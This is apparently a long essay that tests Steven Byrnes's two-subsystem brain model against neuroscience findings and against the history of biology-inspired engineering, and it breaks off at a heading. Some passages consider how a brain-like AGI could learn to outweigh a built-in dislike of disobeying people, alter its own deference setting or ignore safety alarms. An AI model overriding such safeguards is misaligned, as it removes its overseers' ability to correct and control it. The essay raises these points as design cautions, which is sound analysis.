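People process vision both in the cortex and in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Big Think's *No Engineer Would Have Designed the Human Brain the Way It Is* quotes David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, who considers this poor design. He says no engineer would have built separate conscious and unconscious visual systems whose outputs then have to be combined. Begley's *In Our Messy Reptilian Brains* describes the midbrain system as a primitive leftover and says frogs use theirs to aim their tongues at insects.

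Byrnes disagrees and says he would put two sensory systems in an AGI. A mouse needs to run from a diving bird the first time it sees one, and the genome can't wire that reflex to a visual cortex whose contents are learned.

If so, mice should be able to escape without the visual cortex. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) put mice in a long arena with a shelter at one end and showed them an expanding dark shape overhead. Untrained mice ran for the shelter, and they were just as likely to run when the researchers silenced their higher visual areas, the parts of the cortex that do more complex visual processing. Earlier work had also found that the visual cortex has little influence on this reflex.

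The two systems aren't independent, though. Mice can learn that the shape is harmless. The researchers blocked the way to the shelter, showed the shape repeatedly with increasing contrast, and then removed the barrier. After that, normal mice seldom ran. If the researchers silenced the higher visual areas during training, the mice kept running, so those areas were necessary for learning. But silencing them after training made no difference, because the memory depended on changes in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small region below the cortex that can block the escape response. When the researchers silenced that region in trained mice, the mice ran again.

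Here the cortex trained a region below it, while Byrnes's model emphasizes training in the other direction. He could call the memory an adjustable setting, like the connection that strengthens when a mouse wins fights. But a designer who copied this arrangement would let the learned part of a machine switch off a built-in safeguard.

Speed is another possible reason for having two systems. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that mice can react to a looming shape within 250 milliseconds, which suggests a short path through the brain. If speed were the only reason, a machine with fast enough vision wouldn't need a second system. But the mice that Mederos and colleagues tested took 1.73 seconds on average to start running, which seems long enough for the cortex to have been involved.

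Byrnes's argument shows that a machine needs a separate detector if it has to react correctly before its main visual system has learned anything. A robot that learns to see while moving around a house might need one to avoid running over the cat. But engineers could instead train the visual system first, find or add an output that detects cats, and connect that output to the brakes. Evolution can't do this, because each animal has to learn from scratch.

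### What flies and mammals have in common

Three kinds of evidence can help to tell an accident from a necessity. The first is whether the feature evolved independently in several distantly related animals. If it did, it is probably useful for the job, although something else might work too. A feature's age is weaker evidence. An old feature may have lasted because it is useful, or because evolution had no easy way to remove it, as with the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve.

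Fruit flies process smells in both the mushroom body and the lateral horn, which are something like Byrnes's two subsystems. *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers Is Required for Memory* (Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues, 2018) explains that the lateral horn's inputs follow the same pattern from fly to fly, while mushroom body cells seem to sample their inputs at random. Destroying the mushroom body eliminates learned aversions to odors but leaves innate ones, according to *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*.

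Mammals also process smells along two routes. *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain* associates part of the cortex with learned responses and part of the amygdala with innate ones. This supports a division between learned and innate processing, but not Byrnes's map, which puts the amygdala on the learning side. Mice's responses to a looming shadow raise the same problem. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, amygdala damage blocked all of the mice's defensive responses, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the brainstem alone can produce the escape.

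It isn't clear whether flies and mammals inherited the division or evolved it separately. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies*, Byrnes thinks the mushroom body and part of the mammalian forebrain may come from the same structure in an ancestor that lived about 600 million years ago. *Contextual memory reactivation modulates Ca2+-activity network state in a mushroom body-like center* cites similarities in development and structure as evidence for this shared origin. Such questions are difficult even for much more closely related animals. *An insect-like mushroom body in a crustacean brain* leaves open whether insects and mantis shrimps inherited their mushroom bodies from a common ancestor, because the closest relatives of each group have simpler centers of a different kind.

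The division would be better evidence for Byrnes if flies and mammals evolved it independently than if they inherited a single design that lasted a very long time, but he can't claim both. The cerebellum gives him a clearer case. It learns in much the same way as the mushroom body, by adjusting the influence of many input signals in response to a correcting signal, and Byrnes thinks the two almost certainly evolved this separately.

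Flies also combine what they have learned with what is innate. Dolan and colleagues studied two types of neuron in the lateral horn that receive signals from the mushroom body. They trained flies to avoid an odor, then silenced these neurons during a memory test. The flies did worse both immediately after training and three hours later. After longer training, they showed no memory a day later. Silencing the neurons did not change how flies avoided the same odors without training, but the neurons were necessary for innate attraction to some other odors. *Neurogenetic dissection of the Drosophila lateral horn reveals major outputs* reports that about 30 percent of the lateral horn's projections converged with outputs from the mushroom body.

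At least some mixing of learned and innate evaluations is unavoidable. A fly can't approach a smell and avoid it at the same time, so the two kinds of evaluation have to be combined before they reach the muscles. But combining them doesn't require the innate evaluations to be learned or the learned ones to be innate. Byrnes's own model combines the two before the animal acts.

### Engineers' designs and missing parts

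Engineering provides another kind of evidence. If engineers arrive at the brain's design without copying it, the design probably suits the task and not just biological tissue. But AI researchers have borrowed from psychology and neuroscience for decades. For example, temporal-difference learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn, so its resemblance to dopamine signals is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be.

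Researchers can also use optimization to design a model, as Jiang and Litwin-Kumar did for the fly's mushroom body. Their models helped to explain why dopamine neurons respond to things like novelty and movement as well as reward. Reward prediction error appeared as a pattern across the whole population of neurons rather than in a few dedicated ones. This suggests that mixed signals can be an effective solution. But the researchers based the models on the fly's anatomy, and optimization does not favor separate signals unless something penalizes mixing them, so the result doesn't show that separate signals would have worked worse.

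Researchers can also remove part of a brain and see which abilities survive. If an ability survives, the part wasn't necessary for it, at least in that animal. For example, Begley describes people with damage to the visual cortex who say they see nothing but can often grab an object on the first try. Losing an ability is much weaker evidence that the part is necessary in general, because a different design might work without it, just as electric cars run without the fuel line that a gasoline car needs.

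### One chemical with several jobs

Dopamine is a good test case. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and move slowly, so dopamine clearly affects movement. It also acts as a learning signal and makes animals more willing to work for rewards. This makes it hard to tell whether a rise in dopamine is a signal for learning or for movement, a puzzle described in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025). The paper suggests that dopamine contributes less to movement than many researchers have assumed.

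The neuroscientist Joshua Berke has proposed a common purpose for all these effects. As *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* summarizes his proposal, dopamine provides a running estimate of whether something is worth the animal's energy, attention or time. The cells that receive the signal can switch between using it to learn and using it to act. If Berke is right, the mixing of learning and motivation is more than an accident, because decisions about energy, attention and time all depend on the same estimate.

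Experiments that remove part of the dopamine signal suggest that its roles are at least partly separable. *Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses* (2024) describes mice that lacked a protein needed to release dopamine in quick bursts. They still had a steady background level of dopamine, and they moved normally. They also learned to tell a rewarded odor from an unrewarded one, but responded less vigorously. Blocking dopamine receptors altogether did disrupt their movement.

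In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) trained mice to press a lever for water and briefly raised or lowered their dopamine on about 30 percent of trials. Neither change affected how fast or how far the mice pressed the lever. The increases were strong enough to act as a reward in a separate test, so the same brief signal could reinforce behavior without making movements more vigorous.

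*Dopamine in the Brain* describes an older experiment that went further, using mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine. After a dose of caffeine, the mice could learn where to find food in a maze, which became apparent on a later day when the researchers restored their dopamine with a drug. The mice could evidently learn where the food was without dopamine, but they needed dopamine to go after it. However, nobody knew how the caffeine worked, and it may have activated some other signal that substituted for dopamine.

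Other evidence suggests that learning and motivation are more closely connected. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, people reaching for targets adjusted their vigor mid-movement, in proportion to how much better or worse the reward was than they expected. But the study inferred the role of dopamine from people's movements, whereas Liu and colleagues changed dopamine directly. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* is harder to dismiss because it tested a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. People normally learn faster about an increase in rewards when they have to work hard for them, and the drug disrupted this effect.

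Flies have the same mixture. Their dopamine neurons respond to sugar, electric shocks and features of walking. In *Striking parallels between the dopaminergic systems of flies and mammals*, Jovanoski and Waddell emphasize how varied these neurons are in both groups. The mixing is therefore either useful or hard for evolution to undo. An engineer doesn't have to use one signal for several jobs, since a program can store as many separate numbers as it needs.

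### The case that the parts can't be separated

Giving each job its own signal wouldn't stop motivation from influencing learning. A learner in a large world can't learn everything, so it has to choose where to go, what to look at and what to remember, and good choices depend on what matters to it. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* uses recordings from more than 500 flies to show that value can directly affect memory. Dopamine neurons respond to both the innate and the learned value of an odor, and their signals control which memories the fly stores and which it loses.

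Suppose a mouse can explore ten new places a day, some in a field with seeds and some beside a stream. A reward for food leads it to visit nine new places in the field each day and one by the stream. After ten days, it knows 90 places in the field and 10 by the stream. If an experimenter then replaces its reward for food with a reward for water, the mouse will want to go to the stream, but its world model will still be the one it learned while seeking food. Even if it explores nine new places by the stream each day, it will need almost nine more days to know the stream as well as it knows the field.

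Over a lifetime, the same process would affect the mouse's concepts as well as its map. Its wants would determine which concepts it formed, which would in turn determine what it could want next. The mature network might have no part that contained only knowledge or only values.

Learned behavior also relies on innate circuits. Loeb (2018) argues in *The Faustian Bargain of Learned Motor Behavior* that the cortex originally worked by holding back older circuits and then activating the ones it needed. In navigation, it learned when to start, stop and turn, while lower circuits controlled the walking itself. In humans, it took over much more of the detailed control, and Loeb thinks this is why our infancy is so long and helpless.

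If all this is necessary for intelligence, designers can't expect a general-purpose learner to become equally capable whatever reward function they give it, because the reward function would be part of what made the learner intelligent.

### What swapping the reward function shows

Learning and motivation can influence each other constantly and still be specified separately. The maze agents had opposite reward functions but the same learning rule, and programs that learn chess or Go can also share a learning rule. In each case, the reward affects what the agent tries, and therefore what it learns, but programmers can change the reward function without rewriting the learning algorithm.

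This answers the claim that learning and motivation cannot be separated even in principle. The reward inference would fail only if learning rewrote the rule that determines reward and nothing outside the learning could correct it. Neither dopamine's many functions nor motivation's influence on attention shows that this happens in brains, let alone that intelligence requires it.

Programmers can put any reward function in the slot, but some may not produce general intelligence. An agent rewarded only for sitting still, for example, may never learn much about the world. Byrnes accepts this when he predicts that an AGI will need curiosity, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people. Designers would still write the reward function, but they might have much less freedom than the word "slot" suggests.

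Programmers also usually swap reward functions before training starts. If they swap them afterwards, the agent resembles the mouse that knows the wrong places, and it may keep its old learned values for some time. Developers who find a mistake in a mature AGI's reward function can correct the code in minutes, but they can't assume that this will correct the AGI.

Board games are also a poor test of the claim about attention. A chess program gets the whole board as input and can play as many practice games as its computers allow, so it never has to choose between learning about one thing and learning about another. A brain-like AGI in the real world would have to make that choice constantly.

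## Which biological objections threaten which inference

Real brains depart from the two-subsystem model in many ways. Some parts that Byrnes calls innate also learn, some innate reactions run through parts that he says learn from scratch, and hormones from the gut affect both kinds of part. The stepwise test for false models involves identifying which assumptions an inference uses, so it makes sense to sort the main objections by the premise they concern. A finding may be irrelevant to an inference, it may require restating the inference more precisely, or it may be one that would invalidate the inference if it held more widely than it seems to.

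### Objections about location

Even the spinal cord can learn. James Grau and colleagues cut the connection between rats' brains and their lower spinal cords, then shocked each rat whenever it let one hind leg drop. These rats learned to hold the leg up, while rats that got the same shocks regardless of leg position did not. Learning also occurs in unexpected parts of the brain. The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* lists the hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and prefrontal cortex as the usual sites of fear learning, but mice that learned to ignore a looming shape stored that memory outside all four.

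These findings count against the claim that only certain regions learn, but none of the three inferences uses that claim, so I'd call this objection irrelevant. The cerebellum isn't even an exception to that claim, since Byrnes counts it among the regions that learn. The spinal rats still needed something like an innate standard, since their legs could learn to avoid the shock only if the shock already counted as something to avoid.

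The amygdala raises the opposite problem. Byrnes divides it between the cortex and the striatum, which implies that it should do nothing useful until it has learned. Yet mice with a damaged amygdala don't react to a looming shadow. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* reports that hunger neurons also act on connections in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a neighboring region that helps control anxiety and fear. This helps a starving mouse put eating ahead of its other motives.

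Byrnes may have drawn the line in the wrong place. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) suggests drawing it by counting cell types instead. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a fairly small set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great many. Older anatomical work found extreme specialization in the bed nucleus too, so by this measure it looks more like a steering part.

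Moving a region across the line doesn't affect the reward or value inference. The world-model inference only has to be refined to allow that a few cells may have known functions, which was already necessary because of suckling.

Critics also point out that the two subsystems form loops. Cheon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, describe one that starts with inhibitory cells in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating. These cells inhibit other inhibitory cells in the brainstem, which raises dopamine in the striatum. Some striatal cells then inhibit the hypothalamic cells that started the loop. The prefrontal cortex also sends signals to the lateral hypothalamus.

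The premise at stake, that something outside the learning sets the standard, is compatible with a loop. A thermostat and a radiator form a loop, since the radiator warms the room and the thermostat turns off the radiator when the room is warm, but a person still sets the target temperature. Loops do complicate the value inference, because what an animal has already learned can affect how rewarding it finds something now.

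### Signals from the body

Much of what determines reward starts outside the brain. According to *The influence of the subcortex and brain stem on overeating*, neurons in the lateral hypothalamus respond to the hormones insulin, leptin and ghrelin, and release chemicals that change how much dopamine other regions release. The immune system also affects motivation during an infection, by releasing signaling proteins that suppress appetite and make an animal less interested in company.

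None of this weakens the reward inference, because Byrnes's scoring rule already takes inputs from the body. In a robot, a battery gauge could play the role of the hunger hormone ghrelin.

Some of these signals also act directly on the learning parts, which matters for the value inference. Chen and Macosko discuss drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 and have shown promise against addiction. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering parts have receptors for the hormone. So do cells in the striatum, where the drugs affect craving, and circuits of the hippocampus that respond to places and cues associated with drug use. A bodily signal can apparently make a learned cue less attractive without first changing what the person gets rewarded for. The value inference already needed this refinement to account for the salt-starved rats.

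### Hunger circuits that change

Hormones change the reward function's inputs, but experience can also change the circuits that calculate the reward function. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus drive an animal to look for food and eat. *Action of Neurotransmitter* describes a study of brain slices from fed and fasted mice. Excitatory signals reached these neurons twice as often after fasting, but each signal was no stronger. A critic might say that if experience can alter the hunger circuit, nothing fixes the reward function before learning begins.

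Chen and Macosko reply that innate circuits change as stored variables do in a program, not as a neural network does in training. They mention puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers for such changes. The reward inference already allows drives to change in ways the genome sets in advance.

The reply isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring their version of the two subsystems and he helped them write the paper. The reply's strength depends on whether researchers can tell a stored variable from a trained network.

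In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes suggests distinguishing a learning algorithm from a stored variable by asking how many numbers experience can change. A learning algorithm may have millions, while a stored variable may be just one, as when rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it. The chemistry of the synapses won't show which it is, because the same kind of change at a synapse could serve either purpose.

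To test whether a brain circuit stores something about each cue, researchers could teach a mouse 20 cues, ten of which come before food. A circuit with one adjustable setting can only respond more to all the cues or less to all of them, so it will get just ten right. A circuit that gets all 20 right must either store something about each cue or receive the answers from elsewhere. Researchers could then silence its inputs one at a time to find out which.

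The distinction is less clear in the lateral hypothalamus. Cues silence an animal's AgRP neurons before it eats, but only if it has learned that they predict food. The silencing signal comes from excitatory cells in the lateral hypothalamus, which respond more strongly when the food has more calories. Inhibitory cells in the same region are necessary both for learning which cues predict food and for acting on them. *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* (Petrovich, 2018) noted that it was unclear from earlier studies whether the region learned, motivated or linked the two. Cheon and colleagues now think it is deeply involved in the learning.

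That doesn't seem much like a counter. The cortex might tell the cues apart, in which case the hypothalamus could need only a few adjustable connections. But if hypothalamic cells themselves learn to sort many cues, Byrnes is wrong to say that the hypothalamus contains little or no learning from scratch.

Even then, the reward inference would probably survive. Learning that a tone predicts food is different from learning that food is good. If the tone sounds and no food arrives, the body still lacks energy, which activates the AgRP neurons. These neurons also support some of the learning that Byrnes's model attributes to them. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that lost most of these neurons soon after birth were worse at finding food in mazes but performed normally in a water maze and in fear conditioning.

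So plasticity in hunger circuits refines the reward inference. It would break it only if experience could teach the hypothalamus that starving is fine.

### When learned thought overrides an innate reaction

In 1981, ten prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike for a political cause. If an idea can override hunger, it's fair to ask in what sense innate drives anchor anyone's values.

Learned thought might outweigh the innate signal, temporarily alter it, or rewrite the rule that produces it. Only a rewrite that nothing innate can undo threatens the reward inference.

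Fasting seems to be a case of one motive outweighing another. Someone who fasts for religious reasons usually still feels hungry, but cares more about something else. Byrnes would trace that other motive to innate drives as well, perhaps including the one he calls the drive to feel liked or admired. That explanation preserves the inference, but it also means that a learned ideal can outweigh one of an animal's strongest drives, even until the person dies. Designers who gave an AGI an innate dislike of disobeying people therefore couldn't assume that this dislike would outweigh its other motives.

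Placebos even change the signal itself. In a 1978 study, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave placebos to patients recovering from dental surgery. Some patients felt less pain, but their pain got worse when they received naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Apparently the expectation of relief had released these opioids.

Byrnes's model allows for this. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that innate circuits sometimes defer to learned predictions. For example, when a small child meets a stranger, innate circuits detect an unfamiliar adult and frighten the child by default, but if the child's learned predictors predict comfort, the circuits follow that prediction instead.

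How far this loosens the anchor depends on how completely the innate circuits defer. In a simplified version, the signal is a mixture:

signal = d × prediction + (1 − d) × innate reading

Here d is the degree of deference, from 0 to 1. The prediction then learns from the signal, so the error that trains it is:

signal − prediction = (1 − d) × (innate reading − prediction)

Suppose a patient expects pain of 2 while the injury itself rates 8, and the learning rate is one half.

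| Deference (d) | Pain felt at first | Pain expected next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

With d at 0.9, the gap between expectation and injury shrinks by only 5 percent each round, so it takes 14 rounds to halve instead of one. The expectation still converges on the innate reading. With d at 1, the error is always zero, so the patient could walk on a broken leg forever without learning that anything was wrong.

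The reward inference therefore holds even with a great deal of deference, but it fails if the deference is complete and permanent. Placebos usually dull pain without abolishing it, so their effect is far from that. In a machine, designers could keep d below 1, but they would also have to stop the AGI from changing it.

Fear extinction is mostly not a case of rewriting. A rat that has learned to fear a tone because it comes before a shock will stop freezing after it hears the tone many times without one. The fear often returns later or in a different cage, so the old learning must have survived. The rat also never stops disliking shocks. Extinction changes a learned prediction, and the reward inference is compatible with any amount of change in learned predictions.

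The mice that learned to ignore a looming shape are a harder case, because running from the shape is innate. Mederos and colleagues traced how the cortex suppresses this response. The higher visual areas send signals both to the superior colliculus, which contains the innate detector, and to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, which can inhibit the colliculus. Silencing the connection to the geniculate nucleus during training prevented the mice from learning, while silencing the connection to the colliculus made no difference. The cortex had apparently trained the geniculate nucleus to inhibit the detector, without changing the detector itself. When the researchers activated these inhibitory cells in untrained mice, those mice stopped running too.

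The brake may be closer to a stored variable than to a trained network. A drug that activates cannabinoid receptors in the geniculate nucleus had a lasting effect much like that of training, although the mice had learned nothing. A drug that bathes a whole region can't write detailed knowledge into it, so the memory might be a single number. But the drug may have worked differently from training. Researchers could test the single-number idea by training mice on one shape in one arena, then showing them other shapes in other places. If the brake worked only for the original shape, or only in the original arena, it would have to store more than one number.

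The experiment also measured only whether the mice ran, so it doesn't show whether they still disliked the shape. Controlling a reflex is much less than controlling reward. A mouse that ignored a real hawk would still feel its talons, and if it survived, the pain could train it to run again. To refute the reward inference, researchers would have to find that learned activity can permanently change the signals that train an animal, including pain, and that nothing innate remains to reverse the change. I don't know of any such finding.

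In training, mice that could reach their shelter took days and many repetitions to stop running from the shape, while mice that couldn't escape learned to ignore it much faster. An animal that always obeys an alarm has little chance to discover that the alarm is false. But an engineer who lets an AGI ignore its alarms so that it can learn when they are false also gives it a way to learn to ignore the true ones.

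### What a chick knows about its mother

Filial imprinting, the process by which newly hatched chicks and ducklings learn to recognize and follow their mother, threatens the world-model inference more than it threatens the others. According to that inference, designers can't point to a concept before the AGI has learned it. Yet evolution somehow gets each chick to follow one particular hen, even though the chick's genes can't contain a description of her.

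McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews how chicks imprint. They hatch with a crude preference for things that look like a hen, especially around the head and neck, though it appears only after some mild disturbance, such as handling. They also store what they learn in a part of the forebrain called the IMM. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed hen, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage, but not if researchers had removed the IMM beforehand. A toxin that impairs imprinting left the crude preference intact, which suggests that the preference and the learned store are separate.

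The preference only weakly influences what a chick imprints on. In the laboratory, a chick will imprint on a rotating red box with a light inside, and 15 minutes with the box is enough to create a preference for it that lasts at least two days.

Byrnes sketches a similar mechanism for imprinting in goslings. For a few hours after hatching, an innate detector responds to anything roughly like a mother by training a dedicated predictor to recognize whatever the gosling is seeing. Then the training stops for good. The genome fixes where the predictor's output goes, so other innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying near what it learned to recognize. Byrnes says he hasn't read the literature deeply, and in chicks, at least, the learning doesn't stop so neatly. Chicks that met a second object the day after training lost some of their preference for the first, though longer training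 made them more resistant.

If something like this is right, the genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will represent the mother. It provides a slot with a known output and relies on circumstances to fill it correctly. Designers could do the same by reserving a slot in an AGI, controlling what the AGI encountered while the slot was open, and writing a reward function that referred to the slot. They wouldn't need to label anything, and they could control an AGI's early experience far more closely than evolution controls a duckling's.

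Researchers have even filled a slot artificially, by stimulating the IMM with electrical pulses for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts a second. The chicks later approached lights that flashed at the same rate as the stimulation they had received. The same stimulation in two other visual areas had no such effect, so the researchers had to know where to apply it.

A slot may be able to hold a relation between objects, not just a picture of them. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment in which ducklings saw a pair of objects that either matched or didn't. When offered two pairs of new objects, they tended to follow the pair with the familiar relation. A stored picture couldn't explain this, because they had never seen the new objects. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, though, ducklings showed only a weak preference for a familiar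 length of silence between sounds. If one of the options used duck calls, they went to it even when the length of silence was unfamiliar.

A designer who wanted to use the trick would still face three difficulties. The first is that the slot may fill with the wrong thing. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes a male mallard raised by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings. He flocks with mallards but courts geese, because he learned what a companion is from his siblings and what a mate is from his foster mother. In an ordinary nest his mother would also have been a mallard, and he would have learned both correctly.

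The contents also don't stay in one place. In the hours after training, the number of IMM neurons that responded to the imprinted object rose, fell and rose again, reaching about three times its original level the next day. If researchers removed the left IMM soon after training and waited before removing the right, the chicks still remembered the object, and nobody knows for certain where the memory was stored by then. So the unknown-address claim still holds for individual neurons, and sometimes for whole regions. A slot avoids this problem only if its output keeps following the right concept as everything behind it changes.

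The most serious difficulty is finding the crude detector. A crude detector can work for chicks because a hen is a visible object and is nearly always there when they hatch. Human welfare isn't an object, and no simple signal appears when, and only when, people are doing well. A detector for smiles, for example, would fill the slot with smiling instead of welfare.

Chicks may also start life with some knowledge of how objects behave. Byrnes's post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* discusses an experiment by Justin Wood and colleagues, who raised chicks in a virtual world. For four days, some of the chicks saw an object go behind one screen and turn up behind another, thousands of times. In the test, the object they had imprinted on went behind a screen, and all four of these chicks stood closer to that screen, as did the four raised in a normal virtual world. Byrnes suspects a brainstem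 circuit that tracks where interesting things were last seen, but a strong bias in the learning algorithm could also explain the result. Either way, knowledge that hidden objects still exist is one ingredient a designer could use to point an AGI at concepts like human welfare, but it isn't enough on its own.

Imprinting affects the other two inferences less. The value inference assumes that reward changes the value of the concepts active when it arrives, but *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* reports that imprinting needs only brief exposure, with no reward or other consequence afterwards. Evidently, values can attach to learned things without reward. The reward function may also refer to something learned, as when a songbird learns the standard for its song from adults. In that case, a designer who reads the function can't tell what it rewards until the learning has happened.

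I think imprinting weakens the world-model inference more than Byrnes's account suggests. Designers do have more ways to point at concepts than writing code about raw sensations. The inference would fail if a slot could hold a concept as rich as a person's welfare and retain it while the AGI learned, but a duckling's ability to recognize sameness falls some way short of that.

### The objections side by side

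| Objection | Reward inference | World-model inference | Value inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in the cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Innate responses routed through the amygdala | Irrelevant | Refines it: a few cells may have known jobs | Irrelevant |
| Loops between cortex and subcortical areas | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Refines it: past learning affects how rewarding things are |
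| Hormones, immune signals and gut signals | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Refines it: wants depend on bodily state |
| Plasticity in hunger circuits | Refines it: the rule can contain settings that change | Irrelevant | Refines it: wants vary with those settings |
| Cortical override | Would break it if learned predictions could replace the innate signal permanently | Irrelevant | Refines it: a learned value can outweigh an innate drive |
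| Filial imprinting | Refines it: the rule can refer to something learned | Would break it if a slot could hold and keep track of a concept like human welfare | Refines it: values can attach without reward |

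## How well loose biological analogies have guided engineering

Even if every biological objection to the two-subsystem model fails, it is a model of brains, and the three inferences are about machines. Engineers have borrowed rough ideas from biology many times. The best-known cases give some idea of how far to trust this kind of reasoning, if we ask what the engineers borrowed, what they dropped, and whether the borrowed part made the machine work.

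### Powered flight

A bird's wings hold it up, push it forward and keep it balanced. The first successful airplanes kept the curved wing but used a propeller instead of flapping to move forward. For balance, the Wright brothers twisted the wings. Wilbur Wright wrote in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). If the rear edge of the left tip goes down and the rear edge of the right tip goes up, the left wing gets more lift and the bird rolls right.

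The dates make it uncertain whether the Wright brothers borrowed wing warping from birds. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wing Warping* traces the idea to 1899, when Wilbur twisted a long, narrow box and realized that wings could move the same way. The brothers tested it on a kite that year. Wilbur may well have been watching birds by then, but his letter describes a method he had already tried. The general idea wasn't new. Chanute (1910), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, granted that the brothers' mechanism was original but called proposals to twist wings "ancient".

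The brothers also couldn't learn from birds how much lift a given wing would produce. When their 1901 glider performed worse than published figures implied, they measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel. In a letter that the Shapell Manuscript Foundation presents, Orville later described their unpowered flights at Kitty Hawk as the "laboratory work" that made the first powered machine possible. Other builders kept the principle that the brothers shared with birds, which was to give one wing more lift than the other, but they soon replaced wing twisting with hinged flaps.

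### Artificial neurons

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simple model of a neuron. It outputs 1 when its stimulation reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise (Leugering, 2024, *Neuromorphic engineering*). With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both are on, and with a threshold of 1, it fires if either is on. Enough of these units, properly connected, can solve any problem that a computer can. The model leaves out the timing of signals, the chemistry of synapses and nearly everything else about real neurons.

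Alan Turing's theory of computation, as well as biology, inspired McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron, according to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that their paper was the only one John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for a digital computer. Because the same rough model of a neuron helped inspire two machines as different as the ordinary computer and the neural network, it can't have told engineers much about how to build either one.

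Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1958, added learning. Each input has an adjustable weight, and after a mistake the machine changes its weights:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct output − actual output) × input

A single perceptron can't learn to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. To avoid firing when both are off, it needs a threshold above zero. To fire when either input is on alone, each input's weight must reach that threshold. The two weights then add up to at least twice the threshold, so the perceptron also fires when both inputs are on.

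Networks with several layers can solve this problem, but training them took a further idea, backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error backward through the layers. This is hard for real neurons to do. The idea borrowed from biology, a network of simple units that learn by changing their connections, was essential, but it became powerful only with a training method that brains probably don't use in that form.

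### Visual cortex and convolution

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and identified two types. Simple cells responded to patterns of light in particular places, while complex cells still responded if the pattern moved slightly. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of units modeled on the two types. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Their network was one of the first practical convolutional networks, the type that later transformed computer vision.

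A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image. Suppose the image is 28 pixels square and the filter is 5 pixels square. The filter fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. The network learns only 25 weights for the shared filter, whereas it would learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 if each position had its own filter.

Weight sharing assumes that the cells in a layer are identical copies that respond to different places. Hubel and Wiesel had already found in 1959 that simple cells respond to patches of the visual field that vary in shape and range from 4 to 10 degrees across. The false assumption was useful because a 7 is still a 7 when it moves to the left, which is a fact about images rather than brains.

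Fukushima's local filters and stacked layers were inspired by the cortex, and they probably contributed to the success of convolutional networks, as did shared weights, backpropagation, faster chips and large collections of labeled pictures. But they weren't indispensable. Since 2020, networks without built-in convolution have matched convolutional ones on many vision tasks when given enough training data.

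### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, the rule that raised the value of the door in the mouse's maze, partly to explain how animals learn. In second-order conditioning, an animal that has learned that a bell predicts food also learns to respond to a light that appears before the bell. The rule explains this easily, because the light gains value from the bell just as the door did from the junction.

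Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, consider the temporal-difference learning rule inseparable from research on animal learning. But Sutton and Barto already had most of the animal data by 1981, when they published a model of conditioning without the finished rule. They arrived at the rule by working out what problem a learner has to solve when its rewards are delayed. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* also traces reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a series of decisions.

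Wolfram Schultz later recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a signal. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. If the juice is worth 1, the rule gives a prediction error of 1 for unexpected juice, 0 for expected juice and −1 for missing juice.

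This is an impressive match, but the inference went from an algorithm to the brain. Byrnes's three inferences go the other way.

### Close copies and a design that copied almost nothing

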